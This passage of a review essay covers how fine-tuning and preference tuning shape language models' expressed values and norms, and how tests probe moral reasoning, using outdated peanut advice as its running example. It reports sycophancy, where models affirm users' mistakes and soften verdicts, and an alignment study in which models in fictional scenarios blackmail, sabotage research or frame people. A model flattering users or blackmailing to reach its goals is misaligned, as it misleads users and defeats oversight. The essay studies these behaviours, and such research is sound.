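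Rafailov and colleagues solved this relation for the score, which equals β × ln(P ÷ P₀) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the question. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, the probability that a rater prefers *a* to *b* is σ of the difference between the two answers' scores. The constant cancels in the difference, which leaves the expression inside the loss. Developers can therefore train on the pairs without building a separate reward model.

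Suppose a parent asks whether to keep peanut butter from a baby until age three. The preferred answer says that this advice is outdated and that most babies can start at around six months. The rejected answer says to wait. The probabilities below are invented. Real answers have many words, so their probabilities are much lower, but only the ratios matter. β is 0.5.

| | Before preference tuning | After |
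|---|---|---|
| Probability of the preferred answer | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Probability of the rejected answer | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| ln(P ÷ P₀), preferred | 0 | 1.099 |
| ln(P ÷ P₀), rejected | 0 | −0.693 |
| Difference × β | 0 | 0.896 |
| σ | 0.5 | 0.710 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.342 |

The model started out twice as likely to give the outdated answer and ended up three times as likely to give the current one, a sixfold change in the ratio between them. With β at 0.1, the ratio would have had to change 7,776-fold (6⁵) to reduce the loss by the same amount, so a small β lets training move the model much further from where it started. The pair also has less influence as the model improves on it, because its weight in the formula for each adjustment falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.29 at the end.

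This calculation does not include the reason for the verdict. One model could have reached the new probabilities by connecting the LEAP trial with the advice. Another could have learned to answer "that is outdated" whenever a parent asks about keeping a food from a baby. A third could have learned that raters like reassuring answers. All three would have a loss of 0.342 and would differ only on other questions. For example, the second might wrongly answer that waiting until twelve months to give honey is outdated too.

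Adding an explanation to the preferred answer would be of limited help, because training would make even a false explanation more likely if raters preferred the answer that contained it. To reward the reason separately, developers would need pairs of answers that give the same verdict for different reasons. The rejected answer could say, as some of the Chicago parents believed, that babies are given peanut early to find out whether they are already allergic. Even then, training would reward the words of the right explanation whether or not they reflected how the model reached its verdict. Supervised fine-tuning has the same limitation, since it makes every word of an example answer more likely.

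### Where a model's expressed values come from

Preference tuning can teach a norm only if the paired answers it trains on differ on that norm. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that the pairs in standard datasets rarely do. They tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and saved copies during training. They then asked each copy 550 questions on eleven contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

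Supervised fine-tuning quickly set most of the models' values. Training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only one point and that of a supportive answer by 15. These shifts matched the examples, since about 72% of the relevant ones in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. People mostly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration.

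Some of this may be a change in expression rather than in values. GPT-3.5 often declined to take sides, and a model that imitates it will decline too, whichever side it would take if forced to choose. Bhatia and colleagues measure a model's values by the positions it expresses, so they can't separate the two.

They next applied preference tuning with two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and three methods: DPO; PPO, which uses a separate reward model; and SimPO, which resembles DPO but has no reference model. The values mostly stayed close to where supervised fine-tuning had left them, and Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal. But with UltraFeedback, PPO raised support on climate change by 20 points and SimPO by 27, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

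The researchers think this happened because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values and differed in length, tone or style. To test this, they collected 9,453 prompts and had another model write one supportive and one opposed answer to each. They always marked the supportive answer as preferred in one version of the data and as rejected in the other.

With the supportive version, DPO raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. With the opposed version, it moved the model only partway, and opposition didn't become its main position. SimPO raised support by 15 points. PPO hardly changed it, though it had more effect when the researchers let the model move further from the reference model. So preference tuning can change expressed values considerably, if the paired answers differ in stance and the method allows it.

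The study covers only topics that divide people today, not practices that people have abandoned. If its result extends to outdated practices, the effect of preference tuning would depend on how often paired answers disagree about them. For example, two answers that both recommend introducing peanut early, one curt and one friendly, would teach the model nothing about when to introduce it, but the pair could teach it a lot if one answer still recommended delay.

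A reward model can also bring in values that no rater expressed, because developers usually build it from a language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models, some based on Llama and others on Google's Gemma. The models scored every possible one-word reply to questions such as what "the greatest thing ever" is. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while Gemma-based models gave them to words about relationships, such as "love".

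Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the base models. It also reappeared when they trained their own reward models with identical preference data, so the raters can't have caused it. A norm that seems to reflect raters' approval may therefore have come partly from the reward model's pretraining text. They did not look at norms from different periods, but a reward model could in principle carry over older attitudes in the same way.

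### Eleven mixtures of opinion

Liu and colleagues controlled the opinions in the tuning examples more precisely. They took American survey questions that the majorities of two groups answered differently. The groups differed in party (Democrats and Republicans), education or religion. The researchers had a model reword some of the questions in 25 ways for training and kept the rest for testing. They then built eleven training sets, raising the share of examples with the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

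They tuned three base models along five paths, all starting with supervised fine-tuning. One path stopped there. The others continued with DPO, GRPO, DPO then GRPO, or GRPO then DPO. In GRPO, the model produces several answers to the same question, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. The earlier stages of each path normally used a balanced set, so that only the last stage favoured one group.

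To measure the result, the researchers counted how many of the model's answers matched each group's majority:

agreement = *n*₁ ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

*n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of answers that match the first and second group. If *p* is the first group's share of the training examples, then:

amplification = agreement − *p*, when *p* is above 0.5

amplification = *p* − agreement, when *p* is below 0.5

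For example, suppose 70% of the examples give Democratic answers, and the tuned model matches the Democrats on 90 questions and the Republicans on 10. Its agreement is 0.9. Its amplification is 0.2, which is positive because the model leans further towards the Democrats than its examples do. A negative amplification would mean it leans less far.

All the models amplified the imbalance on questions they had seen reworded in training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average amplification was 0.12 on the party questions and 0.14 on the education questions. On questions that the training hadn't covered, the averages were −0.05 and −0.16. The models' answers to these new questions still moved towards a group as its share of the training data rose, but mostly between 30% and 70%.

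The amplification remained when the researchers used a model's full answer probabilities instead of only its most likely answer. Recording only the most likely answer could produce amplification by itself, because a model that gave the Democratic answer a 70% probability on every question would count as choosing it every time. The training path mattered more than the model or the type of group. The two paths that ended with GRPO amplified least.

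When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement roughly matched the mixture in their examples, so most of the amplification disappeared. This made them more representative, but it is poor evidence that they weighed the reasons for each opinion. The survey questions were the same in all eleven cases, so a model that judged them on their merits should not have followed the proportions so closely.

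Liu and colleagues also tried to remove a learned preference. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set of examples brought every copy of Llama back to equal agreement with both parties. DPO with a balanced set left most of the earlier preference in place, and it needed a clear majority of examples from the other side to cancel a strong preference.

Models that give the same answers can differ in how easily researchers can reverse those answers. In one test, researchers partly undid the last stage of training by scaling down the changes it had made to the parameters. This turned 59% of Democratic answers into Republican ones in a model that had learned Republican answers first and Democratic ones second, compared with 1% in a model that had learned Democratic answers in both stages. The same operation might help show whether tuning had covered an older norm with a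 newer one or had only reinforced the existing norm.

These were present-day opinions, so applying the results to outdated practices is an inference. If the results carry over, a model tuned on examples that mostly give current advice could give that advice almost always for the practices the examples cover, but less reliably for others. A developer who wanted to replace an outdated rule might also do better with example answers than with DPO.

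Values can pass from one model to another even through examples that don't mention them. Liu and colleagues had their two opposing tuned models answer ordinary test questions, including school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller models differed in the same direction as their teachers. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a modern model to tune a vintage one.

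### Modern tuning of models from the past

A vintage model is useful for testing whether tuning has added a norm. If the tuned version expresses a norm that nobody wrote down before the cutoff, and no later text leaked into the original training data, the norm must have come from tuning.

Levine and colleagues first tuned talkie on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other old reference works. They avoided ready-made conversations because these would have taught it modern knowledge and modern ideas of what an assistant is like. Next, they had talkie answer new prompts and used direct preference optimization (DPO), with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between it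 and Claude Opus 4.6.

The team acknowledges that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. After this stage, an earlier, smaller version spoke in listicles, the numbered lists common on websites. This was a change in expression, and Levine and colleagues don't report whether tuning also introduced modern norms. It could have if Claude, which was rating how well talkie followed instructions, also gave lower ratings to answers with the attitudes of 1930. Tuning evidently didn't replace all of those attitudes, since people who talked to talkie in Yakura and colleagues' study found that it supported equality in general but not for particular groups. The team hopes to use vintage base models as judges in future.

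Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of TypewriterLM's example answers. Each answer could contain only words from its source passage, written before 1914, and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program discarded any answer that broke this rule. They made two tuning sets, one with about 1,000 examples and one with 287,860. For the larger set, they trained their own 1913 model to write questions to fit the old answers.

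These restrictions reduced performance surprisingly little. A modern judge compared the two tuned versions of TypewriterLM with GPT-1900, a smaller vintage model tuned on answers that modern models had written freely. TypewriterLM won 46.5% of the comparisons when tuned on the smaller set and 42% when tuned on the larger one.

Some modern influence remained, because Claude Opus wrote the questions in the smaller set and language models helped choose which examples to keep in both sets. Old words can also express a new norm. For example, a passage on household management might contain every word needed to say that husbands and wives should share the housework equally. The rule that each answer has to come from a single passage makes this much less likely, but can't exclude it.

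Comparing the base and tuned versions would be more informative than checking the vocabulary. Researchers could give both versions of talkie the same unfinished sentences about, say, married women doing paid work. If only the tuned version favoured such work, regardless of the wording, they could repeat the tuning without Claude and see whether the model still favoured it. Neither team reports such a test.

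### Agreeing with the person who asks

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. For example, a parent who asks how to keep a sibling's peanut butter away from the baby until age three implies that waiting is right. A sycophantic chatbot might only suggest a high shelf, even though it would have called the practice outdated if asked directly.

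In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in moral judgments. They used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Seven models from 2024 and 2025 judged each post as an account of somebody else's behaviour, then replied to it as a message from the user. In one post, a juror had recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the other jurors to convict. One model called this "highly unethical" when the juror was a stranger, but was much gentler when the juror was the user.

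The models withheld between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama-3.3-70B) of their critical judgments when they replied to the user. Their replies were rarely more critical than their judgments. Most of the models became even more lenient when told that the user had been feeling lonely, distressed or otherwise emotional.

These models had recognised that someone broke a norm but didn't tell users so. Part of the difference may be due to the prompts, however, because those about a stranger asked the model to comment on the narrator's actions, whereas the user's message contained only the post. A friend who hears such a story may also offer sympathy before a verdict. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) similarly argues that praise and validation need not mean that a model's underlying judgment has changed.

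Comparing models with people avoids the problem of different prompts but doesn't show why their judgments differ. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), models told users that they were not at fault in 51% of the cases where the same forum had voted that the users were at fault. The models may have been flattering the users, or they may have had different norms from the voters.

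A cleaner test presents the same conflict from both sides. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) counts a model as morally sycophantic if it tells whichever party is asking that they did nothing wrong, since the two verdicts can't both be right. The same test could work for outdated practices. One user could be a mother who wants to delay giving her baby peanut and complains that her sister keeps offering it, and the other could be the sister. A model that reassured both of them would be following the user, even if it could recite the guidelines accurately.

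Shapira and colleagues explain how preference tuning can cause this. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score such answers higher, and training then makes them more common. They tested this with factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average.

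Researchers had a model write many replies and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This made the chosen replies more sycophantic on questions where the reward model gave agreement higher scores, and less sycophantic on the others. A model tuned with PPO also agreed with users' mistakes more often than the version with only supervised fine-tuning.

The mathematics in Shapira and colleagues also suggests that preference tuning should increase sycophancy only slightly when the model already strongly favors either agreeing with the user or correcting them. Other things being equal, the increase is proportional to *q* × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that the model agrees with the user before preference tuning. This product is 0.25 if the model is as likely to agree with the user as to correct them, but only about 0.01 if it already corrects them 99% of the time. If norms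 behave like facts in this respect, preference tuning should make models sycophantic mainly about norms on which they were undecided.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shared mistakes matter most for norms that have changed recently. Many American parents were still waiting to introduce peanut four years after the guidelines changed. A rater who had raised children under the old advice could honestly prefer the answer that repeated it, and the model would learn an outdated norm from feedback collected this year.

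### Training on reasons as well as answers

If tuning on verdicts teaches only verdicts, developers could try including the reasons. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic compared the two approaches in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They used fictional situations in which an AI model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind in 22% of cases.

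The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar situations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then produced new examples with an added instruction that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but in the second it was more likely to discuss why. Training on the best of these sets reduced the rate to about 3%.

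In another set, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant gave thoughtful answers based on the principles Anthropic has written for Claude. These examples didn't resemble the test at all, but three million tokens of them worked as well as a much larger set of examples similar to the test. The resulting model also did best on a broader assessment of misconduct, which suggests it had learned something more general than how to behave in the test situations.

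This is the best evidence here that training on reasons generalises better than training on examples of good behaviour, but reasons were not the only difference. The answers with more ethical reasoning may also have been better written or more consistent. The details of the answers mattered a lot, since the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the principles more closely. A stricter comparison would replace the reasons with irrelevant ones and keep the verdict, length and style the same. If the benefit disappeared, the content of the reasons must have produced it.

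The study also concerned how an AI model should behave, not practices that people have given up. To test those, researchers could tune one copy of a model on verdicts about several revised practices and another on the same verdicts with reasons. They would then ask both copies about revisions not in the tuning data and about old advice that still holds, such as the rule on honey. A copy that had learned only to call old advice outdated would do well on the revisions but wrongly call the honey rule outdated too.

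Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents describing and discussing Claude's principles. They worried that a model might memorise the principles without acting on them, but the models that recalled the documents best also tended to answer open questions better and blackmail less often. Training on a large set of these documents, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The models, including the later Claude Opus 4.5, still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. A model can thus learn to describe a set of norms without fully adopting them in its own answers.

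## Behavioural tests with unfamiliar norms and cases

Language models can predict everyday American norms better than almost any individual American. People can cite this result to argue either that models understand norms or that models only repeat them.

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) uses 555 scenarios, each pairing one of 37 behaviours, such as laughing, reading or kissing, with one of 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus ride or a church visit. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers later asked four models to estimate the average rating for every scenario, and compared each model's typical error with the typical gap between each person's ratings and the average.

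People could give only whole numbers, so the table uses the models' estimates after rounding.

| Model | Average error | People with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.75 | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.88 | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.95 | 96.0% |

The comparison still favours the models, because they predicted the average rating while people gave their own. Someone who knew exactly what other Americans thought but disagreed with them would count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly estimating a shared standard. They suggest that future studies ask people to predict the average too, which would settle the question.

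The models also tended to make the same mistakes. People gave reading in church an average rating of 6.4, for example, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 estimated 2.4. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people were thinking of hymns and scripture. All four models also rated mumbling at the movies too low, although it may be the most polite way to talk during a film. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Chance variation in the human averages would push all the models' errors in the same direction, but by a rough calculation it could produce a correlation of only about 0.1.

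"Read in church" is ambiguous, and a person who took it to mean reading a novel would also have given it a low rating. The models' low rating therefore does not show that they ignored the situation and relied on what "reading" and "mumbling" usually suggest.

High accuracy on familiar norms can't decide the question either, because repetition, dated knowledge and a grasp of reasons could each produce it. Novels, advice columns and forum posts often describe people laughing or crying in the wrong place, and a model could estimate an average rating from them without having learned why the behaviour bothers anyone. The ratings also come from a single month, so they can't show whether a model knows which of these norms have changed. A more informative test would use cases where the usual associations are missing or misleading.

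### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of moral judgment in language models, published between 2020 and 2025. Almost all pointed out the morally relevant facts in advance, and 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer. Only one gave a model raw information and left it to find the relevant facts itself.

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to see how much the highlighting helps. They gave scenarios to people without philosophical training and to six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each person and model had to pick out the morally relevant facts, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and list any further information that would help. In each experiment, almost 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs.

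One experiment used 12 scenarios from published research, including one in which a doctor in a war-torn country has enough medicine for only one of two critically ill patients. The judges thought four of the models identified the relevant facts better than people did. GPT-4o did best, with an estimated 58% chance of beating the human answer. No model did significantly worse than people at any part of the task.

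For the other experiment, the researchers chose 12 unpublished scenarios, removed morally loaded words and left in irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash now did worse than people at identifying the relevant facts. Claude's estimated chance of beating the human answer fell from 53% to 41%. The other three models did about as well as people at this, and all six still did about as well as people at explaining why the facts mattered and reaching a conclusion.

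The comparison favoured people, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each scenario but used each model's first answer. They did this in both experiments, though, so it can't easily explain why models fell behind in only one. A bigger problem is that the scenarios differed between the experiments in two ways, so the models may have fallen behind because they struggled to sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones, or because they lost the advantage of having trained on the published scenarios. The judges may also have responded to style. They rated professional philosophers no higher than other people, so either philosophers have no special skill at this task or the judges couldn't recognise it.

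Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that researchers often underestimate models by asking for the wrong kind of answer. (Lazar also co-wrote the study with the cluttered scenarios.) They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. The models covered 68% to 72% of these points, weighted by importance, when they wrote an ordinary analysis, and 84% to 89% when they wrote their own lists of such points. Models may therefore recognise many considerations that they leave out of an answer.

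But a long list can cover many points without separating the important ones from the trivial ones. The models' lists contained more than twice as many points missing from the philosophers' lists as the other way round. Llama 3.2, with only 3 billion parameters, covered 81% of the philosophers' points by this method, so a high score may not require much understanding. The dilemmas also came with their moral features highlighted, so the test didn't measure how well these newer models find relevant facts among irrelevant ones.

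People who ask a chatbot about feeding a baby don't highlight the relevant facts either. A parent might mention severe eczema halfway through a long message about teething, a house move and a grandmother's opinions. A model that knows the guidelines should still recognise that the eczema is relevant.

### Norms invented for a test

Testers have more control when they invent the norm itself. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether models could learn 48 arbitrary norms from a community's reactions. Thirty-eight were formatting rules, such as including a smiley or writing exactly three paragraphs, and most of these were adapted from an existing test. The other ten used made-up words, such as "plok" in place of "therefore".

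The community consisted of two GPT-5 nano models that knew the norm and discussed difficult exam questions. A newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, could answer more of the questions correctly if it saw their reasoning. But if its message broke the norm, they replied only "No response." The newcomer had to work out the norm from these refusals and from watching the other two models.

The newcomer could not learn the norms from a record of its last ten discussions, and a version that used Claude Sonnet also mostly failed. The researchers then added a helper model that studied past discussions and edited the newcomer's messages to fit the norm. With Gemma 4 31B as the helper, the messages followed the norm 68.5% of the time on average, compared with only about 35% with Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 nano.

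Some of these failures had more to do with carrying out a norm than with recognising it. The messages followed rules about inserting a symbol or fixed phrase 61% of the time, but rules requiring an exact count only 17% of the time. A model might work out that the community wants the word "true" exactly twice and still miscount.

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual members of the community habits that nobody enforced, and the helpers copied many of these too. In one case, the norm required a single symbol, but the helper concluded that every message also needed a second symbol, the word "side", and the made-up word "velmish".

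The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and gave some members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying these habits left less room for anything else. Most helpers kept copying even though they had been told about the limit. With Gemma 4 31B as the helper, the newcomer's accuracy and its compliance with the norm both fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, but Wynn and colleagues cite research in which children copied fewer of them when copying had a drawback.

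The researchers conclude that models imitate a community without working out which behaviour it enforces. But the design of the simplest helper encouraged this, because its task was to make messages consistent with the community's transcripts, which contained the habits as well as the norm. There was some evidence that helpers copied less when they also considered which messages the community had rejected.

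The main objection is that these norms have no reasons behind them. A model could use "plok" perfectly without showing whether it can grasp why a norm holds. To test that, researchers would have to invent a norm with a purpose and then remove the purpose. Suppose gardeners in a village water their plants only after dark, because wet soil attracts a beetle that is active by day. If the beetle dies out, a model that has grasped the reason should conclude that the gardeners no longer need to wait until dark. It should also recognise that some may keep waiting out of habit, or because their neighbours would disapprove if they stopped.

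### Performance with and without the norm in the prompt

Models can also fail to apply ordinary norms when a question doesn't mention them. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, wrote short scenes in which somebody makes an ambiguous request. Someone who asks for "the mug" while serving drinks presumably wants a clean one, but someone washing up probably wants a dirty one. The researchers generated 9,000 scenes from 51 they had tested on people, and asked 12 models which object the speaker meant.

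| Model | Correct without the norms | Correct with the norms listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 3B | 12.0% | 26.6% |
| Average of all 12 | 44% | 71% |

Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models lack strong knowledge of unstated norms but can follow norms once a prompt supplies them. GPT-4.1 may have improved for a different reason. Its training text must have made clear that people serve drinks in clean mugs, so the list may only have clarified what the question was about, much as adding a date did in the Vietnamese test.

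The main objection is that the expected answer was not the only reasonable one. The researchers kept the 51 scenes because the expected object had won or tied for the most votes. Even then, people chose that object alone in only half of their responses, and chose it along with others in about another third. Since people could select several objects, their results aren't directly comparable with the models'. But GPT-4.1's 60% may not be far below what people would score, and its 99.6% shows it followed the list more strictly than people follow the norms. Most of the other models were small, so their results are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

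### Explaining a concept and misapplying it

A model may misapply a concept it has just explained correctly. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) name this failure after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models did so correctly 94.2% of the time.

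The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They misjudged whether an example fitted the concept about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. (The paper reports this as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate, so that guessing scores 1.) They also failed about 40% of the time when they had to write or edit an example. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

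Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, so asking for the definition is a good test. If a model can define a haiku and still misunderstand it in ways that no person would, asking for the definition doesn't test its understanding.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. Peter, who opposes sexism but misses subtle cases of it, has a similar failing. The post also criticises the study for not giving people the same tasks, but accepts the results as some evidence that these models generalise badly.

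Models that reason before answering were more consistent when judging examples they had written themselves. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so in under 2%. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o when models had to answer new questions about a concept and then grade their own answers.

All of these models are now old, and newer ones may apply concepts more reliably. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which measures how far academic evaluations trail behind the best available models, warns that an evaluation isn't wrong just because it tested an older model. Researchers would have to repeat this evaluation on newer models to see whether they do better. They could also test norms instead of literary terms. For example, a model might explain that eating peanut regularly helps a baby's immune system to tolerate it, and then approve of a parent who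 gave peanut once and stopped.

### Rewording that changes the verdict

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured how much wording alone affects a model's verdict. They took 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, had a model rewrite each post in 11 ways, and collected verdicts from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. They also varied how they asked for the verdict.

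| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, the same question again | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| An added remark, for example that friends took the narrator's side | 10.8% |
| The point of view or style of narration | 24.3% |
| The order, with the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The place of the instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
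| No instructions, so that the model replied freely | 55.0% |

Trivial edits made no clear difference, since the models changed about as many verdicts when they were given the same post again without edits. Retelling the story had a larger effect, though it also changed many more words. The figure for free replies is less reliable because another model had to turn them into verdicts. When two people classified a sample of these replies, they agreed on only 66% of them.

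A small change in wording can change a model's verdict. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, even though caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", all three blamed him instead.

The models were least stable on unclear cases. After a rewrite, they changed 54% of the verdicts in which they had blamed nobody, but only 8.9% of those in which they had blamed only the other person. Four models that reasoned at length still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the researchers varied how they asked. Zhu and Lazar cite a study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted moral judgments by more than 30% even in fairly clear cases.

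A model's advice on peanut should be more stable than these verdicts because the guidelines now agree that parents shouldn't wait three years to introduce it. If the advice changes with the wording of the prompt, the model has done badly on an easy test. Stable advice is only weak evidence that the model knows the norm, because it may have trained on the current advice in many wordings.

### A protocol for the peanut example

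Drawing on these studies, a tester could combine several kinds of question about a single norm. The protocol below illustrates this with invented questions. Its predictions are inferences from the three accounts, not experimental results.

The starting question is whether it is outdated to keep peanut from a baby until age three. The tester then makes six changes:

1. Reword the question. A neighbour is holding back groundnut paste until her son turns three. Is she right?
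2. Remove the word "outdated". When can a baby start peanut? The tester also asks whether it is outdated to keep honey from a baby until twelve months, which is still current advice.
3. Name an earlier year. What was the official advice in Britain in 2012 for a baby whose brother has asthma?
4. Reverse the trial's finding. In the fictional country of Velland, a large trial found that 17% of high-risk babies who ate peanut were allergic at age five, compared with 3% of those who avoided it. What should Velland's health committee advise? In a second version, the "peanut" snack in the trial contained peanut flavouring but no peanut protein.
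5. Change the food. A flour made from a newly farmed seed has begun to cause allergies, and its dust is present in most homes. Should babies eat it? In a second version, the flour causes no allergies but contains a poison that babies can't break down until they are a year old.
6. Ask for a feeding plan. A parent wants a month-by-month menu for a healthy five-month-old, up to the third birthday, and doesn't mention allergies or advice.

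| Change | Repetition | Dated knowledge | Grasp of reasons | Accounts left tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | May change with the vocabulary | She needn't wait | She needn't wait | Dated knowledge and grasp of reasons |
| No "outdated" | Current or old advice, and may call the honey rule outdated | Current advice on both foods | Current advice on both foods | Dated knowledge and grasp of reasons |
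| Year | Today's advice or the advice from 1998 | No official advice to avoid peanut or to start it early | No trial result yet to support an early start, if the model has the dates right | Repetition and grasp of reasons, if the model has the dates wrong |
| Trial | Start early in both versions | No stored answer, so probably the usual advice | Avoid peanut for similar babies in Velland, but not on the strength of the flavouring trial | Repetition and dated knowledge |
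| Food | Start early in both versions | No stored answer, or a general rule about allergenic foods | A cautious case for starting the allergenic flour early, and a clear case for waiting with the poisonous one | Repetition and dated knowledge |
| Plan | Whatever baby menus usually contain | Peanut from about six months, perhaps only once | Peanut from about six months and regularly afterwards | Possibly all three |

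The tester should ask each question many times, in new conversations and with web search switched off. If a model changes its verdict on an identical question 8% of the time, 20 attempts at a reworded question would produce two or more changed verdicts by chance almost half the time, but five or more only about 2% of the time.

The questions about wording and the word "outdated" can expose crude repetition, but a model that repeats recent parenting pages could also answer them correctly.

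Only the question about 2012 tests dated knowledge directly. A model that understands why early feeding works but thinks the trial came out in 2010 would recommend early feeding, just like a model that repeats today's advice. The tester could tell the two apart by asking what evidence doctors had in 2012. GPT-5's poor results on superseded medical guidelines suggest that this question would be difficult even for a model with good current knowledge.

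The Velland question is the best test of whether the model's advice depends on evidence. It uses a fictional country because a modern model, unlike a vintage one, has already learned the real result. A model could still answer the version with real peanut correctly by reading the figures in the prompt, much as models recognised revised guidelines when researchers supplied the new evidence. The flavouring version tests for this. Its snack contains no peanut protein, so the figures can't show what eating peanut does, but a model that only compares 17% with 3% will advise avoiding peanut in both versions.

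A chatbot might also stick to real-world advice out of caution, so the tester asks what a committee should advise rather than what the user should do. The tester could also add an irrelevant detail, such as that families in Velland feed their babies from blue bowls. The results in *Reading the Room* are a reason to check whether the model then recommends blue bowls.

The two flours test whether the model can tell when the reasoning about peanut applies. Dated knowledge might include a general rule that babies should start allergenic foods early, which gives the right answer for the allergenic flour, so only the comparison between the two flours is informative. Even then, a model could recommend waiting with the poisonous flour just because the prompt mentions a poison. A harder version would describe what happens to babies who eat each flour and leave the model to work out which is allergenic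 and which is poisonous.

The feeding plan distinguishes least well between the accounts, but it is closest to what a parent might ask for. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) examines cases in which a model calls an action wrong as an observer and then takes that action itself. It also cites earlier work in which models answered questions about privacy better than they respected privacy when acting for someone. A model that knows the advice, or even the reasons for it, could therefore fail to apply it and leave peanut out of the plan.

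To find out, the tester could ask for a second plan that follows current allergy advice. If peanut appears only in the second plan, the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it by default. A plan that includes peanut only once would suggest that the model has learned when to start giving it but not why to continue. If the plan includes peanut every week, the model may have learned the reason or may be copying a recent menu.

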